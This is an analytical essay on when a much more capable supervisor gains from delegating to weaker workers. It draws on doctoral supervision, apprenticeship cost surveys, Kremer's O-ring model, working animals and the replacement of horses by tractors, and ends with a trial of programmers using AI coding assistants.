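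The result reversed on the second attempt. Half the novices repeated the circuit, and those taught by experts improved more. The other half built a different but related circuit, and those taught by experts again did better. An abstract explanation seems to help somebody more with later tasks than with the one at hand. It therefore suits a doctorate, which consists of a long run of related problems, much better than it suits a supervisor who wants a single task finished.

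Neither experiment shows how much more of the expert's time a wider gap would take. Both also compared ordinary people with more and less practice at a simple task, so extending the trend to an agent a thousand times more capable is risky.

*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) comes closer to measuring how the error changes as a gap in knowledge opens. In the first experiment, 131 students went through the same 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered the questions, saw the correct answers and estimated how many people would know each one without studying it. The true figures came from another 100 students, who had already answered the questions without help.

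| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Overestimate of what novices know, in percentage points | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Correlation between estimated and true difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

As the participants learned the answers, they overestimated novices more and became worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. But the change was small, with the overestimate rising by about three points while their own scores doubled.

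One explanation of the curse of knowledge is that people fail to set their own knowledge aside. Tullis and Feder think that learning instead removes useful evidence about what others find hard. Before studying, a participant who struggles with a question has some reason to think that others will struggle too. After two rounds of study, almost every question is easy for the participant, so their own experience no longer shows which ones others will find hard. In a later experiment, Tullis and Feder got people to rely less on their own knowledge, but the participants' estimates didn't improve.

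If this explanation is right, an agent that never found the work difficult would start without the evidence that the participants lost. But this evidence can be lost only once, so the error need not keep growing as the supervisor gets further ahead. The supervisor could also look for evidence elsewhere. Paul quotes Ken Koedinger, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, on the keystroke records of online courses, which show course designers exactly where learners get stuck. A machine could read far more of these records than a professor.

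Koedinger also estimates that experts can put only about 30 per cent of what they know into words. Experts may not notice the shortfall. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) describes people who became more confident that they could explain a subject as their expertise grew, then found they couldn't explain it as fully as they had expected. Well-educated people judged themselves accurately on most topics but overestimated how well they could explain the area they had studied most closely. A professor deciding whether to take a student is therefore likely to underestimate the effort of explaining in the very field she would supervise.

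### What students do to research output

Departments with more doctoral students tend to publish more, but this doesn't show that students help. Good students go where the professors are talented and the equipment is good, and those departments would publish a lot anyway, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU. To measure the students' effect, researchers need a change in student numbers that is unrelated to how productive the professors are.

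*Skilled Immigration and Innovation* (Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus, 2012) examined 2,300 American science and engineering departments from 1973 to 1998. To estimate how graduate students affect a department's publications, it used economic and policy shocks in students' home countries, which affected enrolment more in some fields and universities than in others. According to Borjas and colleagues' summary, extra graduate students caused departments to publish more, and on average a foreign student made about the same difference as an American one.

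This is good evidence that students add to research, but it measures the combined output of professors and students. Suppose a professor writes three papers a year alone, but only two when she supervises a student, who also writes two. The department then produces one more paper a year, even though the professor writes one fewer, unless her name is on the student's work. So the result could hold even if supervision left every professor with less time for research.

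Borjas and colleagues looked at the advisers' own papers. For decades, China sent almost no students to American universities, until Deng Xiaoping opened the country in December 1978. American universities awarded 65 mathematics doctorates to students with Chinese surnames in 1980 and 381 in 1990. The new students went disproportionately to advisers of Chinese heritage, so Borjas and colleagues compared 219 of these advisers with 5,277 others, before and after 1989. All the advisers had published before 1986, which kept the new arrivals out of the sample.

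Before 1989, the average mathematics adviser in either group graduated about 0.17 doctoral students a year. The median doctorate took six years, so the average adviser had roughly one student at a time, not much more than the average law partner's 0.6 associates.

After 1989, the Chinese-American advisers published about 0.167 more papers a year than if they had followed the trend of advisers in departments that few Chinese students joined. That is one extra paper every six years, against an earlier average of 1.5 papers a year. The standard error is 0.089, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to twice the estimate. Borjas and colleagues found no clear change in citations per paper.

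The number of students these advisers supervised barely changed, so supervising more students probably doesn't explain this. They gained 0.077 Chinese students a year and lost 0.050 others, a net change too small to distinguish from zero. The mix of students did change, and the advisers may have found the new students easier to work with. Sharing a Chinese background raised the chance that an adviser and a student would ever publish together by about 17 percentage points. The Chinese students did not go on to publish noticeably more than their classmates, which makes it less likely that they were simply better mathematicians.

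One possible explanation is that a common language or culture made explaining easier. If so, this is a rare case in which *e* fell while the capability gap stayed about the same, and the supervisors' output rose. But Borjas and colleagues had no records of how long advisers spent with students, so they couldn't test this directly.

Among the Chinese-American advisers, papers with Chinese students rose by 0.11 a year and papers with other students fell by 0.06. The net rise of 0.05 was about the same as the rise among advisers in the less affected departments. Most of the advantage therefore came from work that the advisers did alone or with people who had never been their students. Borjas and colleagues suggest that talking to students helped advisers find new approaches to research questions. If that is right, counting only the projects that a student finishes understates the supervisor's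 return.

Departments may also have moved resources towards the advisers who were attracting students. Advisers without Chinese heritage in the departments that received the most Chinese students published about 0.07 fewer papers a year, which roughly cancelled the other group's gain. NBER's *Ethnic Complementarities in Academic Collaborations* (2015), a summary of an earlier version of the study, attributes the decline to having fewer students, and possibly to the extra administrative work that came with having fewer students. Having fewer students seems unlikely to explain the decline, because the total number of students per adviser in this group fell by only 0.004 a year. The administrative work may matter more than it seems, because if a department excuses busy supervisors from committees, part of what a professor gains by taking students comes from the department rather than from the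 students' help.

### If the gap were large and permanent

A professor may be a few times faster than a student, but that advantage usually doesn't last long. The table shows how much supervision a year of the student's work, 1,800 hours in the earlier example, would justify if the supervisor had a larger speed advantage. It assumes that all of the work is usable and that somebody else pays for it.

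| Supervisor's speed relative to the student's | Supervisor's hours that the year's work replaces | Most supervision worth giving, over 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 600 | 12 hours a week |
| 18 times | 100 | 2 hours a week |
| 100 times | 18 | 22 minutes a week |
| 1,000 times | 1.8 | 2 minutes a week |

The professor spends 100 hours a year, or two hours a week, supervising the student, so she breaks even if she works 18 times faster than the student. A supervisor a thousand times faster could still benefit from the student's work if it also supervised about 56 times faster than the professor does. It could read a draft instantly, but it would have more trouble shortening a weekly meeting to two minutes, because the student has to describe what went wrong.

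Training doesn't make supervision worthwhile if the supervisor remains a thousand times as capable as the student. Even a student who never made a mistake and needed no help would save the supervisor less than 11 hours over a six-year doctorate, and any initial teaching would have to take less time than that. Professors can accept a bad first year because students get much closer to their level afterwards. If the gap never narrows, there is also no hope that the student will eventually surpass the supervisor and be worth working with for that reason.

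A student's ideas are also less valuable if the supervisor could have had them in a moment. An exception is a student who knows something the supervisor can't easily find out, and so is ahead in at least one respect, like the person in Ide and Talamàs's example who can solve problems that the machine can't. It is harder to say whether the indirect benefit that Borjas and colleagues suggest would remain, since a professor may learn from a student's questions partly because she hasn't thought of everything herself.

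Funding and credit can remain reasons to supervise however large the gap in ability, because neither depends on how much the student helps. They depend on an outsider with money or authority who wants the supervision to happen, and on a supervisor who cares about what the outsider offers. A university can give professors a reason to take weak students by offering salary, reputation or time away from committees, but nobody could do this for an agent that had no use for those rewards.

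Teaching also remains a reason to supervise, and software that can do a first project weakens it less. A professor who mainly wants the project finished may give it to the software, but one who wants the student to learn still has a reason to give it to the student. However, the more valuable the supervisor's time is, the more the supervisor gives up by teaching, so the agent would have to care more about teaching or do it faster. It could also delegate the teaching. Paul reports that people with intermediate knowledge often help beginners more than experts do, which suggests that even an agent devoted to human learning might leave the lessons to something closer to the students' level.

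## Employers, apprentices and unskilled workers

Few professors keep accounts of what a student costs them, but German and Swiss researchers have spent decades surveying firms about what apprentices cost. An apprentice works in a firm for two to four years while attending a vocational school, and can usually do little of the trade at first. The surveys therefore show when an employer gains from hiring someone who needs a lot of help.

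### How the surveys count costs and work

*Apprenticeship training or external recruitment of skilled workers* (Wenzelmann, Schönfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey of over 3,000 training firms by Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB), covering the 2022/23 training year. An apprentice cost the average firm €26,210 a year. Of this, €15,808 was for pay and social contributions and €6,471 was for trainers' time. The rest went on equipment, materials, courses and administration.

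Almost all trainers are ordinary employees who teach during or instead of their own work, as Schönfeld, Wenzelmann and Pfeifer explain in *Struktur und Aufwand des betrieblichen Ausbildungspersonals*. BIBB therefore measures the opportunity cost of supervision by counting only the work trainers fail to do and pricing it at their wage. If a trainer spends ten hours with an apprentice and gets a tenth less of their own work done in that time, the survey counts one hour.

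The survey values the apprentice's work at what the firm would have paid somebody else to do it. It applies an unskilled wage to simple tasks and a skilled wage to skilled tasks, adjusted for the apprentice's lower productivity, so an hour of skilled work by an apprentice who is half as productive counts as half an hour. Including a few small grants, the average apprentice brought in €18,124 a year, which was €8,086 less than the apprentice cost the firm.

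The Swiss survey uses nearly the same method and reaches the opposite result. *Lohnt sich die Ausbildung von Lernenden?* (Gehret, Kuhn and Schweri, 2025) found that the average apprentice cost 27,990 francs a year and did work worth 32,530, a gain of about 4,540. The table compares three-year apprenticeships in the two countries. A franc was worth almost exactly a euro in 2022. Some figures don't add up because of rounding.

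| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, cost (€) | 27,250 | 26,339 | 27,623 | 81,212 |
| Germany, value of work (€) | 15,433 | 18,764 | 24,089 | 58,286 |
| Germany, net (€) | −11,818 | −7,575 | −3,534 | −22,927 |
| Switzerland, cost (francs) | 25,500 | 26,180 | 30,940 | 82,620 |
| Switzerland, value of work (francs) | 25,330 | 29,920 | 41,300 | 96,560 |
| Switzerland, net (francs) | −160 | +3,740 | +10,360 | +13,940 |

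In both countries the apprentice becomes more useful each year. Swiss firms estimate that a first-year apprentice takes up 6.1 hours of trainers' time a week and is 38 per cent as productive as a skilled worker at skilled tasks. By the third year the apprentice needs 4.5 hours and is 76 per cent as productive.

Net costs vary widely between apprentices. About 26 per cent of German apprentices bring their firm a gain during training, compared with 71 per cent of Swiss ones. German net costs have also risen, from €5,581 a year in 2007 to €6,771 in 2012/13, €6,941 in 2017/18 and €8,619 in 2022/23 (in 2022 prices, averaged over firms instead of apprentices). Swiss surveys have found an average gain since the first one in 2000/01. The total national gain grew from 566 million francs in 2016/17 to 800 million in 2022/23, though simpler wording in the latest questionnaire may explain part of the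 increase.

### How much of the work supervision uses up

In both countries, the apprentice's work is worth about 2.7 times as much as the trainers' time. Supervision alone therefore doesn't make German apprentices unprofitable, and the average firm in either country would gain from an unpaid apprentice. But a large capability gap would eliminate this gain. If the trainers' time were three times as valuable and the value of the apprentice's work stayed the same, supervision would cost more than the work brought in.

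Firms can keep this cost down by spreading a trainer's time over several apprentices. Trainers cost €8,646 per apprentice in German firms with fewer than ten employees, where managers do more of the training, and €4,064 in firms with 500 or more.

Employers can also find work that a beginner can already do. Switzerland's two-year apprenticeships generally attract weaker students, according to Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service. These apprentices take up more of their trainers' time than three-year apprentices do, at 7.7 hours a week in the first year. Yet firms gain 2,190 francs from them in that year, while roughly breaking even on three-year apprentices. Two-year apprentices spend 84 per cent of their time at the workplace on productive work, and at first most of it is work that unskilled employees would otherwise do.

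### When training pays for itself

A German firm that has lost €22,927 on an apprentice over three years can recover some of the money if the apprentice stays, because it does not need to hire a skilled worker from outside. Hiring one costs €13,689 on average, including induction and the newcomer's low output in the first months.

Let *N* be the net cost of training, *H* the hiring cost saved and *V* any further gain from a former apprentice who stays. Training breaks even when the share of apprentices who stay is

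*N*/(*H* + *V*).

If saving a hire were the only benefit, *V* would be zero and the break-even retention rate would be 167 per cent, so the average firm would lose money even if every apprentice stayed. After one year 62 per cent remain, after three years 45 per cent and after five years 36 per cent. At a retention rate of 62 per cent, *V* has to be about €23,300 for each apprentice who stays for the firm to break even. Apprentices who stay for the first year work at the firm for roughly four of the first five years, so each has to bring in about €5,800 a year more than they are paid.

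Nobody has measured this extra gain directly, but it has plausible sources. The firm has watched its apprentices work and can keep the best, while outside applicants are harder to judge. It also avoids a vacancy, which lasted about four months on average in the latest survey. If changing jobs is difficult, the firm may also be able to pay former apprentices slightly less than their work is worth. The calculation combines averages from different groups of firms, and half of firms spend less than €5,700 on hiring a skilled worker, so many need a larger extra gain.

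The average Swiss firm breaks even without keeping anyone. Gehret and colleagues estimate that retention adds another 13,490 francs per apprenticeship.

### Why Swiss firms gain sooner

Swiss firms gain from training apprentices mainly because the apprentices' work is worth 80 per cent more than in Germany. The firms spend more on supervision, with trainers costing 11,847 francs a year for each apprentice, compared with the equivalent of 6,440 in Germany. They pay apprentices somewhat less, but their total costs are still 7 per cent higher.

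Gehret and colleagues link this to job mobility. Switzerland regulates its labour market less than Germany does, scoring 1.6 against Germany's 2.5 on an OECD index of employment protection for 2003. Skilled workers change employers more easily in Switzerland, so a Swiss firm can't count on recovering its costs after training. It tries to recover them during training by giving apprentices fewer practice exercises and more productive work. Dionisius, Muehlemann and colleagues (2009) compared similar firms in the two countries and found that the tasks firms gave their apprentices explained an important part of the difference.

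National retention rates fit this explanation. Ruff, Gehret and Schweri (2026), in *Weiterbeschäftigung von Lernenden nach Abschluss der beruflichen Grundbildung*, report that Swiss firms keep 44 per cent of their apprentices on average, well below the German figure. But differences between individual Swiss firms hardly support it, because a firm that gained 10,000 francs more from training was only half a percentage point less likely to want to keep most of its apprentices.

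Local wages may also matter, because the surveys use them to value apprentices' work. An apprentice who replaces a well-paid worker therefore appears more productive. This is why firms in Ticino, where wages are lower, report less value from apprentices' work than firms elsewhere in Switzerland. The ILO, the United Nations labour agency, warns that differences in method make it hard to compare countries. The German and Swiss surveys share a model, so comparing these two countries is safer than most such comparisons.

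A longer apprenticeship can also give a firm time to benefit from the skills it has taught (Muehlemann and Wolter, 2014). In Swiss four-year apprenticeships, the average firm loses 4,650 francs in the first year and gains 14,330 in the last. But the trade can matter more than the length. In a shorter article on the same survey, Gehret and colleagues report that electricians bring their firms large gains during training, while polymechanics, who make precision parts, leave theirs with a substantial net cost. Firms probably train polymechanics in order to keep them after training.

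### When one mistake spoils the product

The surveys count a half-productive apprentice as half a skilled worker. That is reasonable for painting a wall, because a slow painter still finishes part of it, but not for work in which one bad part ruins the whole.

The economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Production consists of several tasks, each done by one worker. A worker's reliability *q* is the share of the product's value that survives his or her task on average. If capital is left aside, expected output is proportional to

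*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

Because the terms multiply, a firm can't make up for one careless worker by hiring a second.

Suppose a team of ten produces output worth $1 million a year if nothing goes wrong. Careful workers are 99 per cent reliable and earn $60,000 each, while careless ones are 80 per cent reliable.

| Team | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Ten careful workers | $904,000 |
| Nine careful, one careless | $731,000 |
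| One careful, nine careless | $133,000 |
| Ten careless workers | $107,000 |

If the first team replaced a careful worker with an unpaid careless one, it would save $60,000 in wages but lose about $174,000 of output. The careless worker would have to pay the firm about $114,000 a year to be worth hiring. In a team where the other nine are careless, the same swap would lose only about $26,000 of output, so the unpaid careless worker would be the better choice. Careful workers are therefore worth most to firms that already employ careful workers, and Kremer used this to help explain why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries.

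A more capable supervisor could be in a worse position. If the product were worth ten times as much, one careless worker would cost the careful team $1.74 million a year, and free labour would still save it only $60,000.

Checking is one of two things that can change the result. If an inspector caught and repaired 19 out of 20 of the careless worker's errors before they spoiled anything, the worker's effective reliability would rise to 99 per cent. An unpaid careless worker would then be worth having as long as the inspection cost less than $60,000 a year.

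A careless worker can also be worth hiring when nobody better is available. Every post must be filled, so a firm with nine careful workers and an empty tenth post produces nothing. If no careful worker were available for that post, a careless one would be worth up to $731,000 a year to the firm. The firm turns down the careless worker's free labour only because it can hire someone reliable.

### Workers said to add nothing

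In 2010 the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that some people who had lost their jobs in the recession were *zero marginal product* workers, meaning that their employers lost no output by dismissing them. Someone can do useful work and still have zero marginal product if supervising them and fixing their mistakes reduces other workers' output by as much as they produce.

Cowen pointed out that firms had managed well without these workers. By the end of 2010 the American economy was producing about as much as before the recession, with more than seven million fewer people on payrolls. Unemployment was also highest among the least educated, at about 15 per cent for people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 5 per cent for university graduates.

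Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, objected that even in the worst-hit groups, most people still had jobs, and that the unemployed probably weren't so different from them. The economist Garett Jones offered another explanation for the output figures. Many employees, he suggested, build up a firm's future capacity, for example by developing products or finding customers, so dismissing them does no visible harm at first.

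The best direct evidence comes from *Making Do with Less* (2016), in which Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton followed the productivity of individual workers at a large company from 2006 to 2010. Average productivity rose, mostly because the same people worked harder. If firms had simply shed people who added nothing, the increase would have come from the remaining workers being better. The study covered only one company, but American unemployment also fell from 10 per cent in October 2009 to 3.5 per cent at the end of 2019, which would be hard to explain if millions of people had been permanently unable to add anything.

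Some people may still add nothing in particular jobs, and in Kremer's model a worker can do harm. But whether someone adds anything also depends on the supervisor. When the lawyer in the earlier example became ten times faster, her assistant was no longer worth employing even for free, although the assistant was as good at the work as before.

### What unskilled workers are hired for

Employers also hire people who will never be as capable as they are, often because somebody has to be in a particular place. If a site owner earns $500 an hour and pays a guard $160 to watch a gate for eight hours, the pay is worth about 19 minutes of the owner's time. Including ten minutes spent giving instructions, the owner gives up the equivalent of about 29 minutes and saves 480. An owner a thousand times more capable would still need eight hours to cover the shift, so the capability gap doesn't reduce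 the saving. The guard remains worth hiring until a camera or a robot can do the job for less.

Simple tasks are worth delegating when they take much longer to do than to check. If an owner needs two hours to sweep a warehouse but only one minute to check that somebody else has swept it, delegating saves the owner time, leaving pay aside, until the owner can sweep about 120 times faster. A machine may take over the task long before that, and a person might not be able to live on a wage low enough to compete with it.

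Apprentices are different because much of their value lies in the skilled work they will do later. Training them makes sense when skilled workers are scarce or expensive to hire and the apprentice can learn enough to make up for the early losses.

All three reasons for hiring depend on the employer having no better substitute. The substitute for a guard is anything else that can be at the gate, for a sweeper it is anything else that can clean the floor, and for an apprentice it is a worker who is already trained. An employer who could copy its best worker cheaply would have little financial reason to train an apprentice, even one who would catch up within three years.

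## People, ants and working animals

Employers can talk to the people they hire, and most employers and employees could do each other's jobs after enough training. People and animals differ far more in general ability. People have hardly ever put ants to work, but they have worked with dogs and horses for thousands of years, so a wide gap in ability does not necessarily make supervision pointless.

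### Why nobody hires ants

People who expect a very advanced AI to have no use for humanity sometimes say "we don't trade with ants". Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *We don't trade with ants* that the saying is misleading because it suggests that ants have nothing to offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, dig narrow tunnels, look for leaks inside walls and chase pests off crops. People can't get most of this work by force, so they would gain by trading for it.

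Grace estimated what it would cost to have ants clean a cafeteria floor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raised the pay to $5 in case the ants wanted more than subsistence. For their output, she supposed that a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial. That comes to about 70 grams a day, and she guessed that people drop about 50 grams of crumbs a day in a small cafeteria. The colony could therefore keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

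The saving is doubtful even on these figures, since a person who swept the floor in under nine minutes would be cheaper than the ants. But Grace chose sweeping as a job in which ants have little advantage over people, and their advantage would be much larger for work inside a pipe.

She argues that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell a colony which floor to clean or promise it sugar for the work. An ant may also lack the memory to keep a bargain it made five minutes earlier. In the delegation condition, *p* is then close to zero, so delegation isn't worthwhile even if the ants work for nothing.

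Grace concludes that AI's relationship with people would differ from people's relationship with ants because an AI could talk to people. It wouldn't have to convey everything it knew, since simple requests are enough for a useful exchange. But she also notes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. People would then be less useful to AI than ants would be to people if people could talk to them.

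Communication may not be the only obstacle to trade with ants. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky counts it as one of four conditions. A colony that understood a request to mend a pipe would still have to organise itself to do the job, and ant behaviour is probably not flexible enough. People do benefit from insects whose existing behaviour is useful to them. Grace mentions that farmers have used ants against pests since about AD 400, and beekeepers collect honey from bees without needing to communicate with them.

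### Owning instead of trading

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to Grace that being able to communicate doesn't lead to trade either. People communicate with many animals, some of which understand payment and exchange, but people own, breed and direct these animals instead of trading with them. Lassie gets only a biscuit, even if her trainer earns millions. If she disobeys, people can breed a dog that won't. The Syrian wild ass was uncooperative, so people used horses instead and eventually drove the ass to extinction.

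Other readers objected that giving a dog a treat for good behaviour is a kind of trade. Branwen admitted making similar deals with a cat, but thought they were a tiny part of how people interact with animals.

Branwen's reply is a good objection to the hope that a more capable agent would bargain with people, but not an argument that such an agent would have no use for them. Bargaining means agreeing on terms with someone who can refuse, while supervising means directing someone's work and checking it. An employer does both, but a farmer supervises a dog without bargaining with it.

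Bargaining affects the delegation condition only through *c*, the subordinate's pay. An owner has to cover an animal's upkeep but doesn't have to share the rest of what its work is worth. Supervision can therefore be worthwhile for an owner when it wouldn't be for an employer who had to pay a wage. This also means that a subordinate can be well worth supervising and still gain very little from it.

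An animal's general intelligence is a poor guide to whether it is worth supervising. A farmer has much more use for a dog than for a chimpanzee, although the chimpanzee is closer to a person in most abilities. Branwen points out that a research chimpanzee costs more than $20,000 a year to keep, can't perform any service worth that much and may attack people without warning.

### What a herding dog costs and earns

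In *Estimating the Economic Value of Australian Stock Herding Dogs* (2014), Arnott, Early and colleagues surveyed 812 owners about 4,027 dogs and calculated the costs and earnings of a typical dog over a ten-year working life.

| Item | Australian dollars |
|---|---|
| Food and routine healthcare | 6,000 |
| Other veterinary care | 1,000 |
| Share of the cost of dogs that failed | 273 |
| Purchase | 250 |
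| Training | 240 |
| **Total cost** | **7,763** |
| **Value of the dog's work** | **40,000** |

The dog works five hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks a year, which comes to 2,000 hours over its working life. Arnott and colleagues valued each hour at AU$20, a typical farmhand's wage, so the owner gets back 5.2 times what the dog costs.

Training is a very small part of the cost. The typical owner gives a dog four 15-minute sessions a month for a year, or 12 hours in total. About one dog in five fails, which raises the total to 15 hours for each dog that succeeds. A first-year Swiss apprentice takes up about that much time in two and a half weeks. The true figure for dogs is probably higher, because about 35 per cent of owners train their dogs only on the job.

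The owners were volunteers, many of whom may have been unusually keen on working dogs. The figure of eight weeks a year is also an assumption, based on a calendar of sheep-farming tasks. But a dog would cover its costs with about 39 hours of work a year, less than two weeks at the peak rate, so the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were badly wrong.

A more serious omission is the handler's time while the dog is working. The dog's work is worth about AU$32,000 more than the dog costs, enough to pay a farmhand for 1,600 hours. If the handler's time is valued at a farmhand's wage, the dog is worthwhile as long as each hour of its work takes less than about 48 minutes of the handler's attention. If the handler's time were worth AU$60 an hour, the limit would be 16 minutes.

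Commanding a trained dog takes little of the handler's time. Handlers use a few short whistles or words for circling left, circling right, stopping and walking towards the sheep, and the dog works out how fast to run and which animal to turn. Thirty commands of two seconds each take a minute. Watching the flock takes longer, but a farmer moving sheep would have to watch them anyway, and can see at once whether they are going the right way.

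The dog also does things that the farmer can't. Herding dogs can run at up to 37 kilometres an hour and often cover more than 40 kilometres in a day. Arnott and colleagues add that they can cross ground that vehicles can't, climb over and through packed stock in a yard, and draw on a "stock sense" that may be partly inherited. The AU$40,000 figure doesn't include any of this, since it treats an hour of the dog's work as equal to an hour of a farmhand's.

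So although the farmer is far more intelligent than the dog, the dog is better at this job. That would still be true if the farmer became ten times better at planning and bookkeeping.

### Why farmers gave up horses

Horses were also much stronger than their owners, and a driver could direct a team with reins and a few words, but farmers still replaced them with tractors. According to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to under 3 million in 1960. Tractors supplied 11 per cent of the pulling power on farms in 1920, 65 per cent in 1940 and 97 per cent in 1960.

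Farmers replaced horses with tractors because tractors could do the same work at lower cost. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, cites a study of the American South in 1943, which found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating expenses per acre by up to half for some jobs. Horses hadn't become worse at the work or harder to drive, and breeders had made them heavier and stronger during the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

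Upkeep was a large part of the difference. A horse needed daily care, and it needed feed from about three acres of cropland a year whether or not it worked. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours of animal care a year and another 940 million hours of field work. Supervising a horse took as much time as ever, but an hour driving a tractor got more done.

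Earlier machines had not had this effect. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how horses remained in demand through two earlier revolutions in transport. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport led people to move more goods. Railways then put long-distance coaches out of business. Daily coach services between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

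Tractors also started out as a partial substitute for horses. The first petrol models were huge and couldn't work among growing crops, and a 1915 sales booklet said farmers would always need some horses for light jobs. A model introduced in 1924 could cultivate between the rows, and rubber tyres later made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses, though many still had them. Csorba found that about a third of farms still used horses or mules in 1956, but that two thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days a year.

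### Why comparative advantage didn't save them

*Learning more from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, meaning five tons over one mile or the equivalent. A tractor can plough five acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time each takes to plough an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If a farmer has three acres to plough, having the horse plough one lets the tractor haul another 10 ton-miles.

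Suppose hauling earns 20 cents per ton-mile. The horse then adds $2 a day, and the farmer should keep it only if its upkeep costs less than that. Ploughing an acre with the horse also takes a driver a whole day, compared with a fifth of a day on the tractor. Once the farmer counts the driver's time, the horse's upkeep has to be lower still.

Cheaper horses and cheaper feed delayed the switch to tractors. In real terms, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, partly because tractors had reduced the demand for horses. Tractors also helped lower the price of feed. But a farmer still had to provide shelter, veterinary treatment and daily care, and these probably didn't become cheaper in the same way.

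Breeders cut back on raising horses well before farmers stopped using them. Olmstead and Rhode found that breeders raised fewer foals as the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of raising one. By about 1930 they were producing only half the foals needed to keep the population steady. Farmers kept using the animals they already had, and the average age of a horse or mule rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

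### Leontief's comparison with people

The economist Wassily Leontief thought that computers might do to human workers what tractors had done to horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he pointed out that the usual measure of productivity would not have shown that horses were about to be replaced. For horses, that measure is the harvest per horse. If tractors take over most of the work and the harvest stays the same, it rises because there are fewer horses, even as horses become less worthwhile to keep.

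In a 1983 essay that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted, Leontief added that lower wages could postpone the replacement of workers, just as smaller oat rations could have postponed the replacement of horses. But rations and wages can fall only so far, while machines can keep improving. He thought that people, unlike horses, could protect themselves by voting for shorter working hours and for an income that didn't depend on their wages.

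His forecast of steadily rising unemployment did not come true. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that the American rate was above 10 per cent when he wrote in 1982, but had since fallen to 5.5 per cent or lower several times. Some economists explain this by saying that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that people will lose their jobs as horses did, but only while new tasks keep appearing that machines can't do more cheaply. A prediction that canals or railways would end the use of working horses would also have been wrong for a long time.

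The gap in intelligence between farmers and horses was no wider in 1960 than in 1910, so it can't explain why farmers stopped using horses. A machine could replace the herding dog as the tractor replaced the horse. A herding dog costs its owner a little under AU$4 per hour of work, not counting the handler's time. If a drone could herd sheep as well for AU$3 an hour and needed no more attention, the farmer would have a financial reason to switch, even though the dog's work would still be worth more than the dog costs to keep.

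## Programmers supervising AI assistants

A programmer who hands work to an AI assistant has to spend time describing the change she wants and reading the code that comes back. In early 2025, an experienced programmer was usually better at the work than the assistant, though much slower. Researchers have since measured programmers' work with and without AI, and their results show how the value of supervision changed as the assistants caught up.

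### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

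Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic models that were among the best available at the time.

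The tasks took two hours on average. Developers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

The developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so they could have avoided the loss by ignoring the assistant. They probably used it anyway because they misjudged how much it helped them. Some also found the work less tiring with AI, and 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have been willing to give up some speed for easier work.

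### Why delegating lost time

Becker and colleagues labelled recordings of the developers' screens to see how they spent their time. When AI was allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and some of it writing prompts. They spent about 9 per cent reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4 per cent waiting for it.

Reviewing and waiting account for only part of the lost time. Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. Reviewing and waiting took about 15 of those 119 minutes, which leaves 104 for everything else. The developer would have saved no time even if the AI had answered instantly and its work had needed no review. This calculation is rough because the percentages come from only 44 tasks, but it suggests that the AI's drafts were not replacing much of the developers' own work.

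The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. All of them reported having to modify its code, and 56 per cent said they often had to make major changes. So the chance of getting good work from one attempt, *p* in the delegation condition, was probably lower than the acceptance rate. Finding errors also took a lot of work, since three quarters of the developers read every line the AI wrote. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw away all its changes and did the work himself.

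Many of the failures happened because nobody had written down information the model needed. One developer explained that his team knew what data their code would have to handle, including an odd case that required keeping a particular line. The model didn't have this information, and he found it very hard to provide. Another developer compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong part of the project. Missing this context lowers *p*, and supplying it raises *e*.

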